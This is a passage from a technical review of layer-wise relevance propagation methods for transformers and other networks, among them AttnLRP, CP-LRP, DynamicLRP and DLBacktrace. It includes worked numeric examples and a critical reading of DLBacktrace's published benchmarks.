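relevance sent to score i = score i × (relevance of weight i − weight i × total relevance of all weights)

An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so the equal split applies again. For layer normalisation, AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through the division and uses the epsilon rule for the mean. In the example above, this again gives 1.5 and −0.5.

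For "great film", the calculation has three steps:

1. The output's relevance of 3 splits into 1.5 for the value of "great" and 1.5 for its attention weight. The value and attention weight of "film" get nothing, because their product is zero.
2. The softmax rule gives the score of "great" a relevance of 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41. The score of "film" is zero and gets nothing.
3. The 0.41 splits into 0.21 for the key of "great" and 0.21 for the query of "film".

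| Method | "great" | "film" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3.82 | 0.82 | 4.65 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.71 | 0.21 | 1.91 |

AttnLRP assigns "film" some relevance for its query, but 1.09 of the 3 units of relevance do not reach any token. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the missing part to a hidden bias in the softmax. The softmax returns equal weights even when all attention scores are zero, so part of every attention weight does not come from the scores. Achtibat and colleagues regard this relevance as preserved, following Bach and colleagues, who count a bias as an extra unit, but the token scores still add up to only 1.91.

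Earlier transformer versions of LRP enforced conservation at the softmax, which can cause much larger errors. Spreading the missing 1.09 equally over the two scores would give the score of "film", which is zero, a relevance of 0.54. In a real head, a score of zero may be the sum of products that cancel, such as +1 and −1. With a stabiliser of one millionth in the denominator, those two products would get relevances of about 540,000 and −540,000.

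Achtibat and colleagues saw this happen when they asked a language model how high climbers got on Mount Everest in 1922 and explained one digit of its answer. Relevance stayed between −4 and 4 under CP-LRP and AttnLRP but reached 10¹⁵ under the two older softmax rules. AttnLRP highlighted the correct digit in the source text most strongly, while CP-LRP assigned much of its relevance to the start-of-text marker. This is a single example, chosen by Achtibat and colleagues, who developed AttnLRP.

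The two methods also differ in the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. These layers use smooth activation functions, for which gradient × input does not match the output. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early transformer versions of LRP, including that of Ali and colleagues, had no rule for these functions. AttnLRP uses an identity rule, which passes all the relevance to the input because an activation function has one input and one output.

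### Objections to the AttnLRP rules

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split depends on the order of multiplication. For example, if a network calculates 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by first computing 2 × 3, the three inputs receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it first computes 3 × 4, they receive 12, 6 and 6. If it multiplied all three at once, Achtibat and colleagues' general formula for a product of several factors would give each input 8. The function is the same in every case, so the relevances differ because of how the multiplication is programmed.

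To test whether this matters outside arithmetic, You et al. built two small digit classifiers with identical weights that differed only in the order of two matrix multiplications. The two networks' AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of 0.79. Their Integrated Gradients attributions were identical, because that method uses only the function's gradients. Neither network had a softmax. In standard attention, the softmax sits between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so the result applies most directly to "linear attention" models, which leave the softmax out.

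The softmax rule relies on the slope at the current scores, which You and colleagues argue is a poor guide when scores are large but similar. If both words in the example had a score of 10, the attention weights would be equal and the output would be 2. The softmax rule would give the two scores relevances of 5 and −5. With scores of 100, the relevances would be 50 and −50, although no change in attention could move the output below 0 or above 4.

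You et al. conclude that skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, can be the better choice, especially in the middle and later layers. On one of two sets of movie reviews, CP-LRP agreed much better than AttnLRP with the effect of deleting single words, but AttnLRP did better in Achtibat et al.'s own removal tests. Neither set of rules is simply a corrected version of the other, because CP-LRP leaves out the real influence that passes through the softmax, while AttnLRP includes it using an approximation that can be far off.

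Later work has nevertheless built on AttnLRP. For example, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses it to measure how much models that take in text along with images or sound rely on each type of input.

### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier transformer versions of LRP gave this information no relevance. Their method treats each input as a token-position pair and gives each part a share of the relevance.

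Some models add a position embedding to each token's embedding before the first layer. The position embedding may be learned or built from fixed sines and cosines. In either case, Bakish and colleagues use the epsilon rule to divide the sum's relevance between token and position. If the token contributes 3, the position contributes 1 and their sum has a relevance of 2, the token gets 1.5 and the position 0.5.

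Many newer language models, including the LLaMA and Qwen families, use rotary encoding instead. In every layer, it rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues send half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the position and record it separately for each layer. In "great film", the key of "great" and the query of "film" each had a relevance of 0.21, so each position would get about 0.10. This rule cannot be added to CP-LRP, because CP-LRP sends no relevance to queries and keys.

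Bakish and colleagues prove that conservation fails in models that add positions at the input if the position's share of relevance is ignored. Whether this error affects earlier methods depends on how their input is defined. Ali and colleagues checked conservation on the sum of the token and position embeddings, whose relevance already includes both shares. Splitting that relevance between token and position and adding the shares back together gives the same total for each token.

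Rotary encoding makes a bigger difference. The position's half of the relevance stays with its token in that layer, while the other half continues down through the network and may end up at other tokens. The method's final step adds up only the positive relevances over features and layers. This discards evidence against the prediction, so the token scores no longer add up to the output, even though Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules for positions inside attention conserve relevance.

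### Vision transformers and DAVE

Attributions for vision transformers tend to be noisy, so Achtibat and colleagues use the gamma rule in the linear layers of these models. They saw no visible noise in language models and kept the epsilon rule there. They note that the value of γ is crucial for vision transformers. In their removal tests on images, switching CP-LRP to the gamma rule mattered far more than switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP.

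Vision transformers also cut an image into square patches, and the patch edges can show up in the attribution as a grid. *Playing the Network Backward* describes DAVE, a 2026 method by Wróbel and colleagues that addresses this problem. Like CP-LRP, DAVE holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed and sends relevance only through the values. It then applies equivariant averaging: it computes attributions for several transformed copies of the image, reverses each transformation on the resulting map, and averages the maps. The reversal realigns the image content but not the patch grid, so the grid fades in the average.

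DAVE's propagation rules do not require altered inputs, but its averaging step does. Each map still comes from a backward pass through the network, whereas LIME infers importance from changes in the output. The averaging requires several passes, and the result depends on which transformations the designers chose.

### DynamicLRP: rules for operations instead of layers

Each new type of layer has so far required new LRP code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, report that LXT, the software for AttnLRP, supported a short list of model families, including Llama, Qwen, BERT and GPT-2, and needed a modified copy of the code for each. Their program, DynamicLRP, works with the basic operations that make up layers, such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping. It has a fixed set of rules for 47 operations, which can cover many new architectures because these mostly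 rearrange the same operations.

DynamicLRP uses the computation graph, a record that deep-learning software keeps to calculate gradients. Each node in the graph is one operation, with links to the operations that supplied its inputs. DynamicLRP starts at the output and processes a node once every node that uses its output has passed relevance back to it.

The graph often lacks numbers that LRP needs. For an addition c = a + b, the gradient with respect to each input is always 1, so PyTorch, the software that Lee and Millan Arias use, does not store a and b in that node. LRP cannot divide the relevance of c without them. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing it by absolute size:

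relevance of a = relevance of c × |a| ÷ (|a| + |b|)

If a is 3, b is −1 and c has a relevance of 2, the basic rule assigns 3 to a and −1 to b, while this formula assigns them 1.5 and 0.5. The denominator cannot become small through cancellation, which prevents the explosions described earlier. But the formula ignores signs, the same flaw that made Bach and colleagues' example rule useless when it was applied to every layer. Negative relevance can still arise at other operations in DynamicLRP, but at an addition, an input that lowered the sum gets relevance of the same sign as one that raised it. Transformers contain many such additions, because skip connections add each block's input to its output.

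### How promises recover the missing numbers

When DynamicLRP reaches an addition, a + b, it creates a "promise", a record of the relevance it still has to divide. It then searches down the graph from each missing term, noting the operations it passes, until it finds one whose output it can retrieve. For example, if a is a rearranged copy of a ReLU output that PyTorch stored, the program repeats the rearrangement on the stored output to recover a. Once it has recovered b in the same way, it divides the relevance and sends each share down the path it searched. The search always succeeds because every path ends at a weight or a network input, and PyTorch keeps those.

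In real networks, the search from one addition may reach another addition that is also missing its values. DynamicLRP then creates a second promise below the first, recovers the lower addition's values and uses them to calculate those of the upper one.

Skip connections can also halt the process. One branch of a promise may need a number stored at a node lower down, but that node cannot be processed until relevance arrives from the other branch, which has stopped because the promise is incomplete. DynamicLRP solves this by reading the stored number early, without passing relevance through the node. It passes the relevance through later, when all the node's incoming relevance has arrived.

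Relevance passes through each node only once, so computing time grows at the same rate as in an ordinary backward pass. The extra memory use is more noticeable. A standard vision transformer with 779 operations needed 224 promises. On this model, DynamicLRP explained 9.7 images per second using 1.6 gigabytes of memory, while AttnLRP's software explained 6.0 using 0.96 gigabytes. On VGG16, DynamicLRP was slower and used more memory than Zennit, an established LRP program.

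### What the coverage figure means

Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 architectures for images, text, sound and charts, including Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. They report rules for 31,440 of 31,465 graph nodes, or 99.92%. Their counts for the individual models add up to 30,865 nodes, but with 25 uncovered the percentage is the same. Of the uncovered nodes, 24 are a variant of the "split" operation in Mamba and one is a weight normalisation in a speech model. The other 13 models are fully covered. They say both gaps would be trivial to close.

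The figure counts nodes for which a rule exists. It does not measure whether the rules give good explanations, which Lee and Millan Arias tested on only four models. They also changed the settings between models. For the vision transformer, they skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the last multiplication in each attention layer, much as CP-LRP does. They switched on the AttnLRP rules for only one of the two text models. The program can run on a new architecture without new code, but somebody still has to decide which rules suit it.

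Working at the level of operations may also make the order of multiplication matter more. DynamicLRP follows the graph exactly as the code produced it. Where it uses the equal split, it could give different attributions to two programs that compute the same function in different orders, as in You and colleagues' example. Lee and Millan Arias did not test for this.

DynamicLRP is "model-agnostic" only in the sense that it does not depend on a particular architecture. Like other backward methods, it needs full access to the model's weights and activations, and it also needs the complete computation graph.

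## DLBacktrace and its makers' tests on tables, images and text

DLBacktrace, developed by Sankarapu and colleagues, works much as LRP does. It builds a graph with the output at the root and the inputs as leaves, assigns relevance to the root, and passes it down until every input has a share. Each unit holds one relevance value in default mode and two in contrastive mode, one for evidence in favour of the prediction and one for evidence against it.

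LRP usually starts with the output score, but DLBacktrace lets the user choose the starting amount. Sankarapu and colleagues recommended 1 for version 1, and version 2 defaults to 100. Starting from 100 makes the shares easy to read as percentages, but it gives confident and uncertain predictions the same total. The worked examples below start from the output score so that they can be compared with LRP.

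### Default mode

Default mode first divides a unit's relevance among its positive contributions, its negative contributions and its bias. The portion for each group of contributions then goes to the individual inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The result depends on the total that serves as the denominator, and two versions of the DLBacktrace paper print different ones:

- In the version dated February 2025, the total is positive contributions + negative contributions + bias, all with their signs.
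- In another version, it is the sum of the same three amounts without their signs.

In the small network used to compare the LRP rules, h1 has contributions of 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, no bias, and a relevance of 2. The signed total is 2 − 1 = 1, so the positive group gets 2 × 2/1 = 4 and the negative group gets 2 × (−1)/1 = −2. Another minus sign in the formula for the second step turns −2 into +2. Read literally, the February formula therefore gives x1 a relevance of 4 and x2 a relevance of +2, so h1 passes on a total of 6 after receiving 2.

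The absolute total is 2 + 1 = 3, so x1 gets a relevance of 1.33 and x2 gets 0.67, which add up to 2.

The makers probably intended the absolute total. Sankarapu and colleagues attribute any loss of relevance to biases, but the signed formula triples the relevance at a unit that has no bias. The company's undated description of its explanation software, Arya-xAI, also fits the absolute total, since it says default mode passes down a single positive value in proportion to each unit's contribution. The February formula may be a slip in notation, because it would conserve relevance if the symbol for the negative contributions stood for their absolute values. None of this proves which total the released code uses.

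With the absolute total, default mode splits relevance in proportion to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign, unlike the basic, epsilon and alpha-beta rules of LRP. It still fits the general LRP formula in Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*, which covers the basic, epsilon and gamma rules. That formula modifies the weights, then splits relevance in proportion to the contributions the modified weights produce. If no input is negative, replacing every weight and bias with its absolute value gives default mode. On ordinary layers, DLBacktrace is therefore a version of LRP with an unusual rule.

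In the lender's network, the applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000 has a score of 12. The basic LRP rule divides this into +18 for income and −6 for debt. Default mode ignores signs, so it gives +9 for income and +3 for debt. A loan officer would conclude from this that debt supplied a quarter of the score, but paying off the debt would raise the score from 12 to 18.

In return, the attribution becomes much steadier. As with DynamicLRP's rule for additions, contributions that nearly cancel cannot produce huge shares. When an applicant's debt rose from $50,000 to $50,100, debt's relevance went from −15 to about −35 under the basic rule, but only from 1.36 to 1.34 in default mode. Both default-mode figures have the wrong sign, however.

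Default mode also contains a switch for saturated units. Some activation functions, such as the sigmoid, flatten out when a unit's sum is very high or very low. At the high end, negative contributions receive no relevance, and at the low end, positive contributions receive none. The printed formula does not redistribute the withheld relevance, so relevance can be lost here as well as through biases. For example, a unit saturated at the high end, with contributions of 8 and −1 and a relevance of 9, would pass 8 to the first input and nothing to the second, and the remaining 1 would disappear. The switch makes no difference to ReLU units, which are flat only when they are off and have no relevance to pass on.

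### Contrastive mode

Arya-xAI recommends default mode for analysing and pruning a network, and contrastive mode for finding which features counted for or against a decision. A bank that has to explain a rejection would therefore want contrastive mode.

A unit supports the prediction if its positive relevance is larger than its negative relevance, and opposes it if the negative relevance is larger. When a supporting unit's sum is positive, its positive relevance goes to the inputs that raised the sum and its negative relevance to the inputs that lowered it. For an opposing unit with a positive sum, the two relevance values are swapped. Both assignments reverse when the sum is negative. The bias affects the sign of the sum but receives no relevance.

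The alpha-beta rule of LRP also divides positive and negative contributions separately, but it recombines them at every unit in a fixed ratio, with default weights of 2 and 1 in Julia-XAI's *API Reference*. Contrastive mode keeps two separate amounts through every layer to the input.

This can hide the opposing evidence that the mode is supposed to reveal. In the small network, both hidden units contribute positively to the output, so neither receives any of its negative relevance. The unit h1 has a positive relevance of 2 and a negative relevance of zero. It passes 2 to x1 and nothing to x2, although x2 lowered h1. If the positive starting amount is 4 and the negative one is smaller, the final attribution is (3, 1), which is the same as under the z-plus rule and doesn't show that x2 lowered the score.

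| Rule | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Z-plus LRP | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Default mode, signed total | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Default mode, absolute total | 2.33 | 1.67 | 4 |
| Contrastive mode | 3 | 1 | 4 |

When opposing evidence appears, its size can be misleading. Suppose the lender's network starts with a positive relevance of 3 and a negative relevance of 1. For the applicant who owes $50,000, the heavy-debt unit is off, so no unit can receive the negative relevance and debt gets none. At $50,100, the heavy-debt unit lowers the score by 0.04. It is the only unit with a negative contribution, so it receives all the negative relevance and passes it to debt, even though the extra $100 lowers the score only from 3 to 2.93.

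A small change can also reverse signs. Suppose h1 has a positive relevance of 1.01 and a negative relevance of 1.00. Then x1 gets the positive relevance and x2 gets the negative. If the two amounts at h1 swap, x1 gets the negative relevance and x2 gets the positive. Default mode avoids such jumps because it pools all contributions, so evidence that one mode is stable does not show that the other is.

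### The attention formulas

Like AttnLRP and unlike CP-LRP, DLBacktrace sends relevance to the queries and keys as well as the values. The formulas that Sankarapu and colleagues print are plain products:

- relevance of a value = attention score × output's relevance × value
- relevance of an attention score = output's relevance × value × attention score
- relevance of a query or a key = relevance of the attention score × query × key

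The relevance of the whole attention layer is the sum of the relevances of its queries, keys and values.

In the "great film" example, the head's output has a relevance of 3, the value of "great" is 4 and its attention score is 1.1. The value and the attention score therefore each get a relevance of 1.1 × 3 × 4 = 13.2. Multiplying the attention score's relevance by the query of "film" (1.1) and the key of "great" (1) gives the query and key 14.5 each. The value, query and key together get 42.2, about fourteen times the output's relevance. Using the attention weight of 0.75 in place of the score would still give a total of 28.8.

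AttnLRP avoids this growth by dividing by the output and splitting relevance equally. The DLBacktrace formulas do neither, and they also skip the softmax. As printed, they do not conserve relevance, though the released software may rescale the results to correct this. Rescaling them to add up to 3 would still leave "film" with 34% of the relevance, compared with 11% under AttnLRP and none under CP-LRP.

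### What the makers claim for the software

Sankarapu and colleagues say that DLBacktrace needs only the input being explained and no secondary model. They call it deterministic, because the scores "won't change on repeated calculations on the same sample", and conclude that it suits live systems. Version 2 fixes random seeds and selects deterministic GPU operations to keep repeated runs identical. They also promise "consistent and reliable explanations across various architectures and data types".

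Determinism is an advantage over LIME, but every LRP rule has it too. It isn't evidence that an explanation is correct, since a formula that gave each feature an equal share of the relevance would also be deterministic.

The makers' description "model-agnostic" fitted the first version of DLBacktrace poorly. In its documentation, Sankarapu and colleagues told users to build their models from scratch without custom layers and, if they used PyTorch, to avoid operations such as transposing a matrix during the forward pass. Version 2 supports more than 100 PyTorch operations. Sankarapu and colleagues list tests with image networks such as ResNet and VGG and language models such as BERT, LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, users use a separate module and name the model family.

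Sankarapu and colleagues also report that version 2 is much faster than version 1. They timed both versions explaining the outputs of LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on exam questions from the MMLU test, using one RTX 4090 graphics card. They first reported up to 29,000 seconds for version 1 and 20 seconds for version 2, a speedup of about 1,000 times. In a later release, they reported 250 to 30,000 seconds for version 1 and 12 to 18 seconds for version 2, a speedup of 20 to 1,400 times depending on the length of the text.

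They report that version 1's time rose about eightfold each time the length doubled. They describe this as growing "exponentially", but it is cubic growth, which is slower but still steep enough to make long texts impractical. A 30,000-second run takes more than eight hours. Most of the reported gain therefore reflects how slow the first version was. The figures do not compare DLBacktrace with LXT, DynamicLRP or any other LRP program.

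### The test on loan records

Sankarapu and colleagues tested DLBacktrace on one dataset each for tables, images and text. In their results, they list the method as "Backtrace" without specifying a mode.

For tables, DLBacktrace's makers used records from the lender Lending Club and a four-layer network that predicted with 89% accuracy whether borrowers would repay. They explained the network's predictions for 1,024 test cases with DLBacktrace, LIME and SHAP, and computed two measures, "MPRT" and complexity, for which lower is better.

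| Method | MPRT, mean | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.933 | 0.934 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 2.570 |
| SHAP | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.650 | 0.699 | 0.669 | 1.234 |
| DLBacktrace | 0.562 | 0.579 | 0.561 | 0.557 | 0.552 | 2.201 |

Complexity describes how widely an attribution spreads over the features. Sankarapu and colleagues call DLBacktrace's higher figure "computational complexity" in one place, but it does not measure computing time. They also link complexity to entropy, a standard measure of spread. If the figures are entropies with natural logarithms, the attributions were as spread out as an equal split among about three features for SHAP, nine for DLBacktrace and thirteen for LIME. A shorter explanation is easier to read, but a network that uses nine columns needs all nine in its explanation, and the measure cannot distinguish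 a faithful long explanation from a vague one.

Neither measure tests whether the columns with high relevance are the ones the network used, so the loan test provides no direct evidence of faithfulness, even though Sankarapu and colleagues give credit scoring as a main reason for wanting explanations.

### What "MPRT" measures

Sankarapu and colleagues say MPRT stands for "Maximal Perturbation Robustness Test" and describe it as how much an input can change before the explanation changes significantly. By that definition, a higher figure would mean a more robust explanation, but they treat lower figures as better in their results. It is also unclear why a test that alters inputs would give a separate figure for each layer of the network.

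*xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same company about a software package for evaluating attributions, defines MPRT differently, as "Mean Pixelwise Robustness". It calculates this as the average change in the model's output when each pixel changes in turn. This formula does not include the attribution, so every explanation method would get the same figure for the same model and images. The loan test produced three different figures for one model, so it must have used a different formula.

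MPRT is most likely the model parameter randomisation test, which replaces trained weights with random ones and checks that the attribution changes. Seth and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) for MPRT, and for a smoothed version they cite a 2024 paper by Anna Hedström and others with "model parameter randomisation test" in its title. Hedström is also the first author of Quantus, the toolkit they use for their image measures. A randomisation test also fits the figures in the table. Randomising one layer at a time gives one figure per layer, and if that figure is the similarity between the old and new attributions, lower is better.

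Sankarapu and colleagues take 0.562 as a sign of robustness, meaning that the explanation withstands changes. But in a randomisation test, an explanation scores better if it changes when the weights do. If the score comes from such a test, DLBacktrace's lead would show that its attributions depend more on the trained weights than LIME's and SHAP's do. That is useful, but it doesn't show how the attributions respond to small changes in an applicant's data. An average similarity of 0.562 would also mean that much of the attribution stayed the same after the trained weights were randomised.

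LIME's figure raises a further doubt because it stays at about 0.93 whichever layer the table refers to. LIME works only from the model's outputs, which should change considerably when a layer is randomised. If the figures are similarities, the randomisation hardly changed LIME's explanations, and the experiment needs checking before anyone relies on the ranking.

Published definitions may not match the company's software in other cases too. Seth and colleagues define faithfulness for tables as an average of products of absolute values, which cannot be negative, but their example on a dataset of iris flowers returns −0.568. Their complexity formula cannot exceed 1, but the same example returns 4. Their formula for Max-Sensitivity measures changes in the model's output, whereas Sankarapu and colleagues use the usual definition, which measures changes in the attribution.

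### The test on images

For images, Sankarapu and colleagues used 500 test pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network, ResNet-34, had 75.85% accuracy. They compared DLBacktrace with four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient; Integrated Gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from gradients inside the network.

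Faithfulness correlation measures how strongly the importance of altered pixels correlates with the change in the output, so higher is better. Lower is better for Max-Sensitivity and for pixel flipping, a removal test that alters the most important pixels. Sankarapu and colleagues left infinite values out of the averages marked with an asterisk.

| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Max-Sensitivity | Pixel flipping |
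|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.010 | 1,070* | 0.249 |
| Plain gradient | 0.011 | 154* | 0.253 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.018 | 158* | 0.252 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.009 | 169* | 0.253 |
| DLBacktrace | 0.199 | 0.617 | 0.199 |

DLBacktrace came first on all three measures, and Sankarapu and colleagues conclude that it is "more reliable and robust" for images. Its faithfulness correlation of 0.199 is clearly higher than the others but still low, since a straight-line prediction from the attribution would account for only about 4% of the variation in the output. The other four methods' correlations are close to zero, so by this measure they carried almost no information about the altered pixels.

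The comparison figures behind the enormous gap in Max-Sensitivity are hard to trust. The distance between two finite attributions cannot be infinite, so either some attributions contained infinite values or the software divided by zero. The same fault could have inflated the finite values that remained in the averages. Satkiewicz and colleagues measured a Max-Sensitivity of 1.14 for gradient × input on ResNet50. The networks, images and methods differ, but a hundredfold difference suggests a problem with the calculation in at least one of the experiments.

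Max-Sensitivity also depends on the scale of the attributions. If the software does not rescale attributions before comparing them, starting DLBacktrace with a relevance of 100 instead of 1 would raise its score from 0.617 to 61.7 without changing the ranking of the pixels. Sankarapu and colleagues do not report the scale of the attributions they compared.

Even so, a low Max-Sensitivity score for default mode is plausible, because dividing by absolute totals prevents the extremely large relevance values that other rules can produce. But the loan example shows that a stable explanation can leave out negative evidence. If a method never reports such evidence, its explanations have fewer ways to change, which tends to give it a lower, and therefore better, score.

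Pixel flipping separates the methods less clearly. The four gradient methods lie within 0.004 of each other, and DLBacktrace is about 0.05 lower. Sankarapu and colleagues did not include a random pixel ordering, so the results don't show whether a score of 0.25 is better than chance. They also give no margins of error for the 500 pictures.

The network misclassified about a quarter of the test pictures, which may have affected the results. Sankarapu and colleagues observe that explanations of poorly performing models tend to be unstable and widely spread, so a test on a more accurate network could produce a different gap between the methods.

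### The test on film reviews

The text test used SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and a version of the transformer BERT. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.926. Sankarapu and colleagues replaced tokens one by one with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded the model's confidence. They did this twice, once in order from the most to the least relevant token and once in reverse.

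Each run gives an area under the confidence curve. A good attribution should produce a small area when the most relevant tokens are removed first and a large one when the least relevant are removed first. Delta AUC is the second area minus the first, so higher is better.

| Method | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Delta AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −6.723 | 46.756 | 53.479 |
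| SmoothGrad | 14.568 | 38.264 | 23.696 |
| Attention rollout | 16.123 | 37.937 | 21.814 |
| DLBacktrace | 15.431 | 30.690 | 15.259 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.955 | 21.714 | 1.759 |
| Random order | 25.068 | 25.684 | 0.616 |
| Input gradient | 27.784 | 19.340 | −8.444 |

Since one of the areas is negative, the "confidence" must be some kind of raw score, not a probability between 0 and 1. The methods can still be compared, because they were all tested on the same model with the same measure.

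DLBacktrace did far better than a random order, so its attributions contained information about which tokens mattered. But it came fourth of six methods, behind even attention rollout, which simply combines the attention weights of successive layers. Its Delta AUC was less than a third of Integrated Gradients'. It came closest to the top methods at finding the most important tokens, where it slightly beat attention rollout, and was weaker at identifying unimportant ones.

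Sankarapu and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients did better but call DLBacktrace "promising and competitive". Integrated Gradients uses a baseline and won by a wide margin, which counts against their broader case for avoiding baselines. The test itself may explain part of that margin, since replacing words with a neutral placeholder resembles comparing them with a baseline.

The attention formulas may explain some of DLBacktrace's weaker result, because BERT is the only transformer in the benchmark. The notes for version 2, released after the benchmark, list "critical fixes" for BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, so the published scores may not apply to the current program.

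### The missing comparison with LRP

None of the three tests compared DLBacktrace with a version of LRP, which would have been the most informative comparison because LRP also divides relevance backward through the network. Without it, the tests cannot show whether an advantage comes from DLBacktrace's own rules or from backward propagation in general. This matters most for text, where the input gradient did worse than a random order and CP-LRP and AttnLRP were the obvious methods to compare with DLBacktrace.

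The company did later compare DLBacktrace with LRP on a different task. In *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025) used attributions to decide which units a network could lose. They trained VGG19, ResNet50 and a vision transformer on four sets of medical images, including bone X-rays, endoscopy pictures and fetal ultrasound scans. For each network, they selected ten training images per class, added up the relevance of each internal unit and disabled the units with the lowest totals. They tried choosing the images at random, by the network's confidence and from clusters of similar images.

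If the relevance scores are good, removing the lowest-scoring units should reduce the network's accuracy only a little. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, as a range over the three ways of choosing images, with negative values meaning that accuracy rose.

| Units removed | LRP | DLBacktrace | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.1 to 0.0 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
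| 30% | 1.6 to 2.7 | 5.4 to 5.9 | 2.6 to 3.9 |
| 50% | 19.6 to 20.5 | 21.5 to 23.9 | 22.4 to 25.5 |
| 70% | 38.2 to 39.7 | 38.4 to 40.0 | 37.5 to 39.8 |

LRP did best at 30% and 50%, and at 30% it lost less than half as much accuracy as DLBacktrace. Malik and colleagues ranked DLBacktrace second overall and Integrated Gradients third, but at 30% Integrated Gradients did better than DLBacktrace with every way of choosing images. At 70%, the three methods lost almost the same amount, nearly 40 points.

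Results varied widely across datasets and networks. At 30%, DLBacktrace's average loss of 5.4 points had a standard deviation of 11 points, compared with 4 points for LRP. Vision transformers often kept their accuracy after losing more than 65% of their units, while ResNets usually stayed stable only up to 30%. With only twelve combinations of dataset and network, a few bad cases could account for much of the gap. Malik and colleagues did not report results for removing units at random or by the size of their weights, so it is unclear how much the attributions helped, even for LRP, which did better.

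Pruning tests relevance inside the network, averaged over many images, so a method could do well at it and still explain a single prediction poorly. But it is a fair test of one use the makers propose for DLBacktrace, and the result deserves some weight because it went against the company's own product.

One possible reason for LRP's lead is how it treats signs. Malik and colleagues found that removing a small share of units sometimes improved accuracy, and they suggest that these units were harmful or noisy. LRP rules that keep negative relevance can rank such units at the bottom. DLBacktrace's default mode with the absolute total gives a large positive relevance to a unit that strongly opposes the correct answer, so it would keep that unit and remove a harmless one first. Malik and colleagues do not say which LRP rule or DLBacktrace mode they used, so this explanation is untested.

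## What the mathematics says about doing without a baseline

LRP and DLBacktrace require no baseline, but in many networks the basic LRP rule gives exactly the same attributions as Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. Other rules correspond to comparisons with less obvious inputs that nobody chose.

### The basic rule is gradient × input

In the small network used to compare the LRP rules, the basic rule and gradient × input both gave (5, −1). Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the two agree in every ReLU network. The proof works down from the output and shows that each unit's relevance equals its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

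1. The output unit's relevance is the score itself. The gradient of the score with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds there.
2. Suppose the claim holds for one layer. An active ReLU unit outputs its sum unchanged, so its activation divided by its sum is 1. The basic rule therefore sends input i the amount gradient × weight × input i. An inactive unit has no relevance to send.
3. Adding up what input i receives gives input i × the sum of (gradient × weight) over the active units. By the chain rule of calculus, that sum is the gradient with respect to input i, so the claim also holds one layer down.

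The unit's sum in step 2 includes its bias, so the proof covers networks with biases, provided that the software counts the bias in the denominator. Sarpong and Commey require that the network have no biases because their version of the rule leaves the bias out.

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input exactly equals Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. Doubling all the inputs to such a network doubles every activation, and an input of zeros gives an output of zero. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) uses this scaling property to prove that gradient × input adds up to the output. The same property means that each ReLU stays either on or off along the line from zero to the input, so the gradient is constant along that line. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients on this line, so it also gives (5, −1) in the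 small network.

The method introduces a baseline of zero when it multiplies the gradient by the input. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments whose total future value is 1.05 × the first amount + 10 × the second. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, need no baseline, and they show that an extra dollar would return more in the second investment. For someone with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, multiplying by the inputs gives $105,000 and $10,000. The order reverses because these figures compare each investment with having none.

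### Zero depends on the coding of the data

Lee and Millan Arias derive the epsilon rule from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus its slope times the distance from that point. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its slope term:

relevance sent to input i = unit's relevance × slope for i × (input i − reference i) ÷ (unit's sum − sum at the reference + ε)

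In a weighted sum, the slope for an input is its weight. If every reference value is zero, the numerator becomes the ordinary contribution, and if there is also no bias, the whole formula becomes the epsilon rule. The epsilon rule therefore uses a reference of zero in every layer.

If the unit has a bias, its sum at the reference is the bias, so the derivation leads to a denominator without the bias. But Lee and Millan Arias print a denominator that includes it. Including the bias makes the denominator the unit's value rather than the difference between that value and the value at zero.

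In a hidden ReLU layer, zero has a clear meaning: the unit below is inactive. In the input layer, its meaning depends on how somebody prepared the data. Suppose the lender from the loan example records income and debt as differences from the average applicant, who earns $20,000 and owes $30,000. Centring data like this is a routine step before training. The surplus unit becomes

ReLU(2 × income difference − debt difference + 1)

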